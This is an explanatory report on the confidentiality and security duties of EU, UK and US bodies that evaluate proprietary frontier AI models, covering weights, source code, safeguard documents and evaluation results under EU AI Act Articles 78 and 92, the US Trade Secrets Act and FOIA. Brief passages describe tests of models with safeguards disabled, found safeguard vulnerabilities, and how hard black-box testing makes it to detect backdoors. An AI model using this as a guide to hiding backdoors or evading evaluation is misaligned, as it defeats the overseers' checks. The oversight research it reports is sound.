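# Confidentiality and security duties of regulators with access to proprietary frontier AI models

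## What a regulator receives when it examines a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Many of the companies that train these models (developers, or "providers" in EU law) keep them closed, which means customers can send questions and get answers, but the model stays on computers the developer controls. Governments increasingly want more access than customers have, to find out whether a model could help someone break into a power company or make a pathogen, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop it. Evaluators are the officials or outside experts who do this testing for a public authority. They may receive material that few of the developer's own staff see, some of which could be dangerous if misused. Their confidentiality and security duties govern what they may do with this material and how well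 they must protect it.

### Who holds access

Six public bodies matter most as of December 2026. Several are not strictly regulators, because they test models but have no power to punish developers.

- The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has access by statute: *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, provides for evaluations and for fines on a developer that refuses access.
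- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has no power of its own under Article 92, so it depends on a developer's agreement or on the Commission.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models by agreement with their developers.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that now bears the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also relies on agreement.
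- The US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), but developers choose whether to give the government access to them.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, works from binding rules that oblige companies to file their algorithms and undergo a security assessment before they offer certain AI services to the public.

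Access that depends on agreement can stop. In September 2026 AISI reportedly did not have access to Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards from the American developer Anthropic (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The Trump administration had also asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release. It had dropped the request by October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

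### API access and internal access

With application programming interface (API) access, an evaluator sends inputs to a model on the developer's computers and receives outputs, without seeing the model's internals. Internal access can include the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the numbers computed while it processes a particular input), its source code, or the computers that host it.

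A regulator can answer some questions from a model's inputs and outputs, without inspecting its internals. One is whether a model can break into a well-defended company network by itself. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI built a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in and had OpenAI's models attack it. The two Astra models found a way through. A failure would have been less informative, because the models might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. AISI also ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which no ordinary customer could do, so a government's API access can be much broader than a customer's.

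It is much harder to tell from outside whether a model contains a backdoor, a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An evaluator who does not know the trigger has to guess it from a practically endless number of possible inputs. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) judge backdoors very hard to detect through inputs and outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. Internal access makes backdoors easier to find, but an evaluator may still miss them.

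The same paper divides access into black-box (queries and answers), grey-box (a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word) and white-box (full access to activations and related signals, and the ability to retrain the model in custom ways). EU law now extends to white-box access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the detailed rules for evaluations, allows the Commission to request API access, internal access, source code, weights and the hosting infrastructure, up to and beyond every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The regulation lists "internal access" separately from code and weights, but the term in its wider sense above covers them all.

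An evaluator can examine a model's internals without taking a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can do some white-box work on the developer's premises, or through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Two evaluators with "internal access" may therefore pose very different risks.

### What changes hands

The table sets out what an evaluator may receive or produce, who else would want it, and what its loss would cost.

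| Asset | Who would want it | What its loss would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Competitors, who can train their own models on them; people seeking dangerous instructions | Little for ordinary answers, much more for successful answers to weapons or hacking tests |
| Versions with safeguards removed | Criminals and hostile states | Misuse until the developer cuts off access |
| Activations and word probabilities | Competitors trying to reconstruct the model | Design details and, in extreme cases, some of the weights |
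| Source code | Competitors; intruders looking for flaws | Engineering know-how and a view of weak points |
| Weights | States, criminals and competitors | The model itself, permanently |
| Training details and data | Competitors; copyright claimants | A technical lead, and possibly lawsuits |
| Security documents | Anyone planning to bypass safeguards or steal the model | Weaker defences until the developer rebuilds them |
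| Evaluation results | Attackers, rivals, investors and foreign governments | Exposure of flaws before repair, and of an unreleased product's abilities |

Evaluators ask for a version without safeguards because a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it could do. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, explain that such "helpful-only" versions show the upper limit of a model's capabilities, and that comparing them with the protected version shows how well the safeguards work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both bodies models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Anthropic also shared details of the safeguards' architecture, documented vulnerabilities, the specific requests that its policy prohibits,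 and live scores from the classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for harmful content. The list does not include weights, but a thief could still learn a lot from the documents alone about how to get past the company's defences.

Developers have some reason to be reluctant to share a model's word probabilities and activations. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its internal design from the probabilities alone. Activations and gradients (which show how a change in each weight would alter the output) could allow an evaluator to reconstruct more of the model.

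Training details are valuable because they save money. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and a single published technique, FlashAttention, is claimed to speed up one core calculation 7.6-fold. A competitor who learns a similar unpublished method gets the saving without doing the research. Training data may also contain personal information that the developer cannot lawfully pass on, or copyrighted works that the developer would rather not discuss.

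Evaluation results are the only asset on the list that the government helps create, so officials can easily overlook them when listing a company's secrets. CAISI and AISI found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's safeguards before and after release, and the company used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. Until a vulnerability is fixed, an attacker could use the test report to exploit it. The developer's internal test records can be just as sensitive, since transcripts may contain hazardous biological information as well as ways around the safeguards.

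### Why weights are a special case

Regulators have long held valuable company secrets, such as drug manufacturing processes and merger plans. Someone who steals a manufacturing process still needs a factory, and a merger plan loses most of its value once the companies announce the deal. A model's weights are closer to a finished product. To run them, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The stolen copy would run without the developer's monitoring and usage limits. The research organisation RAND (2024) reported training costs of 78 million US dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

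Weights are also compact for what they contain. RAND put the largest models of 2024 in the terabytes, and a portable hard drive can hold several terabytes. Copying leaves the original in place, so no missing file reveals the theft. However, RAND treats the size of weights as an advantage for the defender, because an unauthorised transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than the transfer of a small file. That advantage depends on someone monitoring every network where a copy is stored, including the regulator's if it holds one.

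Weights differ from other assets because nobody can undo their loss. They are not the easiest asset to steal, since an engineer can memorize a model's architecture. But while a developer can close an evaluator's account or redesign a compromised filter, it cannot recall a file that strangers have copied. Leading models have already leaked in this way. RAND cited leaks from Meta and the French developer Mistral, though it counted only one of the two as a clear case.

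Outside evaluators rarely hold a model's weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) says that some high-stakes tests involve direct access to weights, but that developers tend to grant it only to evaluators they have close relationships with, such as their own employees.

### Three separate duties

People often use "confidentiality" for three obligations: not to disclose information, not to use it for another purpose, and to protect it against theft. An evaluator can break any one of these without breaking the others.

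An official who describes an unreleased model to a journalist breaks the duty not to disclose. An intelligence agency that learns during testing how to defeat a model's safeguards, and then exploits the method in its own operations, would be using the information for another purpose, even if it told nobody. An expert who leaves the material on a laptop that a foreign service then breaks into has failed to protect it, even if they never disclosed or misused it.

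Each duty needs its own safeguards, because a confidentiality promise does not stop a hacker and encryption does not stop an authorised user from putting the material to a new use. The duty not to use information elsewhere is probably the hardest to enforce, because someone can breach it without using any document. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another.

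Recent legal texts separate the duties. The American order, as published in the Federal Register, makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements and lists cybersecurity, use and nondisclosure separately. It leaves the content of those requirements to a voluntary framework. The White House finalised that framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. In the EU, the European Commission's regulation requires outside experts to keep secrets and to maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. It also bans lawyers and technical advisers who see the Commission's file on behalf of a developer under investigation from disclosing documents and, as a separate obligation, from using them for other purposes.

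### The evaluator's own secrets

Evaluators also need to keep some information from developers, chiefly their test questions. If the questions enter a model's training data, the model may score well because it has seen them before, and the test no longer measures ability. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leakage in about half of the 31 models it examined. Ordinary API access creates this risk because the questions reach the developer's computers in plain text. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but the evaluator still has to trust that no copy survives by accident.

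A thorough test of hacking or weapons knowledge may itself contain information that the government wants to keep from spreading, and the American order requires a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities.

Bucknall and colleagues formally define the resulting conflict. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. A privacy problem exists when the two sets overlap ($P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$). The problem is mutual when the evaluator's private information also overlaps with what the owner requires ($P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$). "Information" here includes knowledge of what the other party is doing, which a developer can get from computer logs. A European Commission regulation allows the Commission to make a developer switch off logging that could track its use of a model,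 as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Switching off the logs protects the test questions, but it also removes records that the developer could have used to notice an evaluator, or an intruder with the evaluator's password, trying to extract the model.

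## Secrecy duties under the EU AI Act

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model, and Article 78 sets out the matching duty of secrecy. The Commission has adopted two implementing regulations that specify in more detail how this duty applies to outside experts. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union adds a general duty of professional secrecy, which forbids officials to disclose what they learn in their work. These rules are fairly clear about who must keep a developer's secrets but much vaguer about how well a regulator must protect them.

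### When the rules began to apply

Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 113, which contains the Act's timetable, lists it by name among the provisions that apply from that date, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows. The *Article 78* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu wrongly gives 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments from July 2026, changed other entries in the timetable but not this one. The list of amendments on EUR-Lex goes straight from Article 77 to Article 95, so Articles 78 and 92 themselves are also unchanged.

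Article 92 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, because it is not among the early provisions. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date for the start of enforcement on general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, disputed some reports that the investigatory powers applied a year earlier. The detailed rules for evaluations, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, came into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after Article 92 began to apply.

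The secrecy duty therefore began to apply a year before the power to compel access. It also covers anything a developer voluntarily gave the AI Office during that year for the purposes of the Act.

### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 binds the Commission (and so the AI Office), the national market surveillance authorities that check AI products, and notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk products. It also binds "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*). A natural person is an individual and a legal person is an organisation such as a company or university, so this includes a freelance tester and probably a company that runs the Commission's test servers.

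All of them must protect five kinds of interest. The first is intellectual property, trade secrets and confidential business information, expressly including source code. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Confidential business information is the wider class of non-public company information. Article 78 does not mention model weights, but the unpublished weights of a commercial model easily meet the definition of a trade secret. Published weights do not, although their developer may still keep its training code secret.

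The other four interests are the effective enforcement of the Act, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. Enforcement includes inspections, investigations and audits, so the paragraph probably also protects an evaluator's test questions. If so, an official who gave the developer the questions before a test could breach the article, which also protects the developer's code.

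Paragraph 2 places three further duties on the authorities:

- They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk of AI systems and for exercising their powers.
- They must have "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures.
- They must delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

The first of these duties also improves security, because a regulator cannot leak information it never collected. If API access is enough to answer a question, paragraph 2 is a strong argument against requesting the weights. The paragraph seems to cover model evaluations under Article 92, even though it refers to the risk of "AI systems" and the Act treats models separately from the products built on them. It also applies to the authorities' powers under the Act in general, and evaluating models is one of those powers.

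Paragraph 3 covers information that authorities exchange in confidence, including information about high-risk AI systems used by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities. If disclosing information about such a system would endanger public and national security, the recipient must first consult the national authority that supplied it and the authority that uses the system. When one of these authorities has developed the system itself, the technical documentation stays on its premises. Market surveillance staff can see it or obtain a copy only if they hold the appropriate security clearance. The Act has no equivalent rule on where a frontier model's weights are kept or who may access them.

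Under paragraph 4, the secrecy duty does not stop the Commission and national authorities from exchanging information and warning each other of a danger, including across borders. The duty also does not override obligations to provide information under a member state's criminal law, so a company's material could still reach a prosecutor.

Under paragraph 5, the Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulatory authorities in other countries. The sharing must be necessary and comply with the relevant international and trade agreements, and a confidentiality arrangement with the other country must guarantee adequate protection. The paragraph does not require anyone to get the developer's consent or to inform the developer. It is unclear whether the UK's AISI or the US's CAISI would count as a "regulatory authority", since neither can punish a developer.

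### The power to demand access

The AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model for two purposes, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may check whether a developer complies with the Act, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the Office. The Office does not have to request information before investigating systemic risks.

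Under Article 92 of the European Commission's consolidated text, the request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusal. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the company's own tests and safeguards.

The Act limits access to source code more strictly for national authorities examining high-risk AI systems than for the AI Office. Article 74, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows national authorities to see the code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and only after tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Article 92, which covers the AI Office's access, lists source code as a possible means of access without repeating these conditions. A developer could still invoke the "strictly necessary" rule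 in Article 78, but it could not insist that the AI Office try every other method first.

Under Article 2 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission must issue a decision that identifies the technical means, components and conditions of any access it demands. It can demand access to weights and hosting infrastructure, employee-level access, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while the evaluator is interacting with it. It can also set minimum connection speeds. The developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation, so it cannot comply by offering a connection so slow that the tests would take months.

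The same article empowers the Commission to have the developer's logging switched off. Developers object on security grounds to this power and to requests for weights, and a later section examines their objections.

Access under all these demands must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is a looser test than the strict necessity required by Article 78. But an implementing regulation cannot lower a standard in the Act it implements, so Article 78 should still govern what the Commission collects. The long list in Article 2 is best read as a set of options, with the Commission having to justify each one it chooses.

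Article 2 also refers to "access to model weights", which does not necessarily mean a copy of them. The regulation neither requires the weights to stay on the developer's servers nor rules out a transfer to the Commission, so the decision in each case has to settle whether the Commission receives a copy.

### Trade secrets and their exception

A developer cannot refuse access simply because the material is a trade secret. Article 92 obliges it to supply what the Commission requests, and Article 78 would make little sense if authorities never received trade secrets. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, the 2016 law that lets companies sue over the theft or misuse of their secrets, gives no ground for refusal either, because it leaves in place other EU rules that require companies to reveal secrets to public authorities. Giving a secret to an official who must keep it does not make it public,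 so the developer can still enforce its rights to the secret against everyone else.

A refusal can lead to a fine. Simmons & Simmons put the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that AI companies arrange their operations to exploit differences between jurisdictions, but noted that the Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

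Trade secrecy remains relevant to how much access the Commission should have. A developer can argue that a test on its own servers would give the Commission the information it needs as well as a copy of the weights would. Developers should also mark their secrets carefully, because if the Commission opens formal proceedings and asks a company to identify the confidential parts of its documents, the Commission may treat anything the company fails to identify as not confidential.

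Article 78 itself contains an exception to the protection of trade secrets, which it borrows from Article 5 of the Directive. That article lists the cases in which a court must dismiss a company's claim over a trade secret:

- the person was exercising the right to freedom of expression and information, which includes the freedom of the media;
- the person revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest;
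- workers told their representatives something that the representatives needed for their role;
- the person was protecting a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

The Directive makes this exception a defence for someone whom a company is suing, while Article 78 uses it to limit a public authority's duty of secrecy. If an evaluator found that a developer had concealed dangerous test results, the evaluator would not need the exception to tell the Commission, which is entitled to the information anyway. The exception would matter if the Commission did nothing and the evaluator went to a newspaper.

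Even then, an evaluator who relied on the Directive alone would be taking a considerable legal risk. Its exception applies only to the first of the five interests in Article 78, so the evaluator could still be in breach for damaging an investigation or national security. Article 339 of the Treaty has no matching exception.

### Who faces which sanction

Article 78 sets no penalty for a breach. It refers to "Union or national law", so the consequences depend on who broke the duty and which other rules apply to that person.

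| Person | Main rules besides Article 78 | Sanction in the EU texts |
|---|---|---|
| Commission official | Article 339 of the Treaty; Staff Regulations | Disciplinary measures, up to removal from post |
| Scientific panel member | Article 339; Regulation 2025/454 | "All appropriate measures", including dismissal from the panel |
| Outside expert whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model | Article 339; Regulation 2026/1755 | Loss of the appointment |
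| Contractor who supplies a service but is not an appointed expert | The contract and national law | None |

Article 339 forbids members of the EU institutions, members of committees, and officials and other staff to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies. The duty continues after they leave. The Staff Regulations, the EU's employment code for its civil servants, contain a similar ban on unauthorised disclosure. Their contents list, in EUR-Lex's *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC)*, places disciplinary measures in Article 86 and the disciplinary procedure in Annex IX.

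In practice most penalties are mild. In 2016 IDOC, the Commission's investigation and disciplinary office, recorded one written warning, six reprimands and 14 financial penalties. One case in its breakdown of breaches concerned confidentiality rules. These figures are a poor guide to how the Commission would treat a leak of model weights, because they are old and probably none of the cases involved anything as valuable as a frontier model.

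The Commission can also dismiss an official. The economist Bernard Connolly had published a book about European monetary policy without permission. The Commission removed him from his post in January 1996 but let him keep his pension rights, and the EU's Court of First Instance rejected his challenge in 1999, as a later judgment on BAILII recounts. His case did not concern a company's secrets.

On 1 June 2026 the Commission announced the 60 members of the scientific panel, who may also conduct evaluations under Article 92, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Each member signs a declaration of confidentiality, which the Commission publishes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) also requires members to comply with Article 339 and with two Commission decisions on the security of classified and sensitive unclassified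 information.

If a member breaks these rules, the Commission may take "all appropriate measures, including dismissing the expert". The regulation lists no other measures. The phrase appears to be standard wording, since the Commission used almost the same words for an unrelated scientific advisory group.

Panel members face stricter rules for documents than for models. When members ask the AI Office to obtain information from a developer, only the rapporteur (the member who leads the task) and the contributors may see it, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first declare that they will use it only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it confidential. The AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a security risk. These conditions apply to requests for information under Article 91, but Regulation 2026/1755 does not repeat them for a panel member who examines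 a model's weights under Article 92.

**Outside experts and contractors.** The Commission can choose an evaluator through an open call, take one directly from the scientific panel, or hire one through public procurement. Article 3 of Regulation 2026/1755 applies to all experts who conduct an evaluation for the Commission, however they were chosen. Paragraph 2 requires them to keep sensitive information confidential in accordance with Article 78 and to maintain security protocols. Paragraph 3 requires them to comply with Article 339 of the Treaty, whose wording might not otherwise cover independent contractors because they are not officials. Paragraph 4 extends the duties of authorities under Article 78(2), including deletion, to experts, with any changes needed to fit their situation.

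Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess the security protocols that the expert has or can use, but the regulation sets no minimum standard for them. The Commission must also check the expert's independence, which the later section on vetting covers.

The regulation's only sanction is that the Commission may end the appointment of an expert who "fails to maintain adequate measures" to protect business secrets. This sanction is weak, because a consultant with other clients may lose little if one assignment ends, whereas a developer that refuses access risks a fine set as a percentage of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can partly correct this imbalance in the contract, for example with financial penalties or a right to inspect the expert's computers, but the regulation does not require it to. National law may also allow a prosecution or a claim by the developer, though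 this will vary between member states.

A cloud company or repair technician whom the Commission hires for support is not an "independent expert", so Article 3 does not apply to them. They probably fall under the general duty in Article 78(1). The cybersecurity and deletion duties in Article 78(2) bind only the authority, which would have to pass them on by contract.

### An example: code in private notes

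Suppose the Commission appoints a university researcher to look for a backdoor in an unreleased model. The researcher copies forty lines of the developer's training code into a personal note-taking app, which stores its files with a commercial cloud company. Nobody else reads the notes.

The first step is to ask whether the fragment is confidential. Source code is on the protected list, and forty lines that show an unpublished training method would almost certainly be secret, but code from a public software library would not be secret merely because the developer uses it.

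It is less clear whether the researcher has disclosed anything, which Article 339 forbids. They have told nobody, although one could argue that storing the notes on a cloud company's servers amounts to disclosure. Either way, the researcher has breached their security duties. They promised to maintain the "confidentiality, integrity and availability" of the information, which in computer security means keeping it from unauthorised people, protecting it against alteration and keeping it accessible to those who need it. Keeping a copy in a personal app, outside the protocols that the Commission assessed, breaks that promise even if no outsider ever opens it.

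The researcher might reply that they needed the lines for their report. That may justify copying them, but it does not justify keeping the copy in a private account. The researcher should have put it in storage the Commission had approved. The duty to delete it would then apply once they no longer needed it for the report.

The consequences depend on the researcher's position. An appointed expert could lose the assignment. If they also sit on the scientific panel, the Commission could try to dismiss them from it. An official who did the same would face disciplinary proceedings.

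If the appointment ends before anyone notices, the obligation to maintain security protocols ends too, because it lasts only "throughout the duration" of the appointment. The duty not to disclose continues under Article 339, and the duty to delete should still apply to the forgotten notes, but the Commission can no longer use its main sanction, which is ending the appointment.

A year later the researcher uses the method in their own project, without publishing the code. Article 339 refers only to disclosure, not use. The developer might have a claim under national trade secrets law, because under the Directive, using a secret is unlawful when it breaches a duty to limit its use. To win, the developer would have to find out about the project and show that the method came from its code and not from the researcher's own work.

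### What the rules leave open

None of these rules sets a technical security standard for holding model weights. Article 78 requires "adequate and effective" cybersecurity, and Regulation 2026/1755 requires "appropriate" protocols from experts. Neither specifies encryption, separation from the internet, limits on copying, or the kind of attacker to defend against. Flexible wording is useful in some ways, because attack methods change faster than regulations and a short API test needs less protection than a copy of the weights. But it gives developers no fixed standard to hold the Commission to, and experts little guidance on what security measures to buy or build.

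The rules on sending material to the Commission do not fill the gap. Article 14 of Regulation 2026/1755 requires digital transmission and a qualified electronic signature on documents. The signature shows who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but it does not hide the contents. The Commission may, but need not, issue technical specifications for transmission. If digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult, a developer may send documents by registered mail or, if that fails too, by hand. These provisions suit case papers, but there is no separate procedure for model weights.

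Article 78 sets no fixed deadline for deletion and does not require the authority to prove to the developer that it has deleted every copy, including backups. Neither Article 78, Article 92 nor Regulation 2026/1755 requires the Commission or an expert to tell the developer about a security breach. A developer that wants breach notices or a certificate of deletion could ask the Commission to include them in the conditions of access.

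The Act also limits the use of information more clearly for AI systems than for models. Since the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office has been the sole supervisor of many AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. The new Article 75a, in the text on EUR-Lex, requires that information the Office collects under it "be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". An accompanying recital, which explains the law but is not binding, adds that authorities should not move information between enforcement of the AI Act and enforcement of the EU's rules for large online platforms unless the company agrees.

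Article 92 does not expressly limit how the AI Office may use the information it obtains. If the Office examines a chatbot under Article 75a and the underlying model under Article 92, an express limit on use covers only what it learns about the chatbot. For the model, the developer would have to infer a limit from the stated purpose of the request and from the rule that authorities may keep data only as long as that purpose requires.

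## Secrecy duties in United States and British law

Neither US federal law nor British law has a secrecy rule specific to AI evaluators like Article 78. In both countries, developers give access by agreement, and that agreement and older laws about government information protect their secrets. The American laws protect developers fairly strongly against disclosure by federal employees. British criminal law mostly protects the state's own secrets, so developers there rely more on the civil courts.

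### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, covers much more than trade secrets. Its text in the U.S. Code, *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021), makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose, to any extent "not authorized by law", information from their work that relates to a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work or apparatus. This applies whether the company filed the information or an official learned it during an examination. Unpublished weights and code are clearly covered. An official's account of how a developer organises its training runs probably is too, even if a court would not call it a trade secret.

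The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine, and a convicted official must also lose their job. General sentencing law normally caps the fine at 100,000 dollars for an individual, but a court can impose up to twice the offender's gain or the victim's loss, which could be very large if model weights were leaked. An official who passed trade secrets to a foreign government could face up to 15 years in prison under the Economic Espionage Act.

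Prosecutors must show that the official knew agency policy, a regulation or a law forbade the disclosure, according to the Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived section of its manual. An honest mistake about the status of a file is therefore not a crime. Cases are rare. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page of federal prosecution data, showed two for fiscal year 2026 as of August.

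The Act has two large gaps for AI evaluations. First, it does not generally cover contractors. Apart from federal officers and employees, it applies only to a few groups, such as private-sector staff on formal assignment to an agency. An outside biologist whom CAISI hires to test a model would usually have a contractual duty of secrecy instead. Congress has closed this gap for pesticides, where wrongful disclosure by a contractor is also a crime.

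The second gap is that the Act, like Article 339 of the EU Treaty, covers disclosure but not misuse or careless storage. Federal ethics rules forbid employees to use non-public information for private gain, and the Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires agencies to protect their systems. Employees can lose their careers for breaking these rules, but neither law gives the developer a simple way to recover its loss.

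### Who can enforce it

The leading case on enforcement is *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). The Defense Logistics Agency planned to release Chrysler's affirmative action programme for a Delaware plant after outsiders requested it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the carmaker sued to stop the release. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, because the Act is a criminal statute that Congress did not intend as a basis for private lawsuits. But the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, lets a company ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information. The court can then decide whether the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act.

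A developer that learns of a planned release can therefore go to court before it happens. If an employee has already leaked the material, the review procedure helps little, and only the Justice Department can decide whether to prosecute. The developer could try to sue for damages under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some lawsuits over wrongs by federal employees.

In *Chrysler*, the Court held that the Trade Secrets Act covers even releases approved by the head of an agency, rejecting the government's argument that it was only an anti-leak law. It also held that an agency regulation can authorise disclosure under the Act's "authorized by law" exception only if Congress gave the agency power to make such a rule and the agency followed the required procedure, including public notice and a chance to comment. The Labor Department's disclosure rules met neither condition, although they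 rested on an executive order.

CAISI therefore could not legalize publishing a developer's secrets by announcing a new policy on its website. An executive order probably could not either, unless it drew on a power granted by Congress. This matters for Executive Order 14409, the 2026 order on testing frontier models, because the White House has declined to disclose the legal basis of its testing framework, according to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026).

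### Freedom of information requests

Anyone can request federal records under FOIA. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is "obtained from a person" and is privileged or confidential. For decades, many courts asked whether releasing information that a company had to submit would substantially harm the company's competitive position. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for figures on how much individual shops received through the food-stamp programme.

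The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider both conditions and explains that the assurance can be express or implied. An agency can give one in a letter, a regulation or a notice on its website. If the agency instead tells companies in advance that it will publish what they send, the information loses its protection when they submit it.

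A developer should easily meet the first condition for weights, because it keeps them even from most of its own staff. It should get the second in writing. Harm still matters, though, because FOIA now allows agencies to withhold records only if either they foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects or another law prohibits disclosure.

*Chrysler* also established that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but do not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act usually requires the agency to withhold a developer's information that falls under exemption 4, because federal courts have read the Act as covering at least everything in that exemption.

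Evaluation results fit this scheme less well. If CAISI discovers a way around a model's safeguards, it has produced that finding itself, and it is debatable whether it "obtained" it from the developer. Exemption 4 would more likely cover a passage that reveals the design of the safeguards than a test score alone. The government may have other grounds for withholding a dangerous finding, such as classification, but those protect the government's interests, and the developer cannot require the government to use them.

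### When disclosure takes property

The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. It objected to laws that let the EPA publish some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

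The result depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

| Date of submission | The law at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of secrecy for this data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | An explicit guarantee for data the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | The statute told companies which data the EPA could use or publish | No |

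The Court reasoned that the Trade Secrets Act did not count as a promise for the first period, because it punishes unauthorised disclosure but does not guarantee that the government will never authorise disclosure. The Act gave even less assurance against use within the agency. But in the middle period, Monsanto had good reason to rely on the guarantee, and both publication and use for a competitor's benefit could amount to a taking of its property.

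The usual remedy is compensation. The Court refused to block the EPA from acting, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. This remedy would work poorly for model weights, because a court would struggle to estimate their value and nobody can reverse their release. A constitutional claim also requires an act that the government authorised, so it would probably not cover a hack or a leak by a rogue employee.

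Congress has a lot of freedom under *Monsanto*. If a future law required developers to submit safety tests and clearly stated that the government would publish them, a company that then submitted its tests would find it hard to claim a taking. The government would have less support from the case if it obtained model weights by promising secrecy and later decided to disclose them.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

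No federal statute obliges a developer to let CAISI test a model. CAISI's work began with two agreements in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as memoranda of understanding under which Anthropic and OpenAI would provide access to major new models before and after release. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.)

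On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements, which a spokesperson said "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

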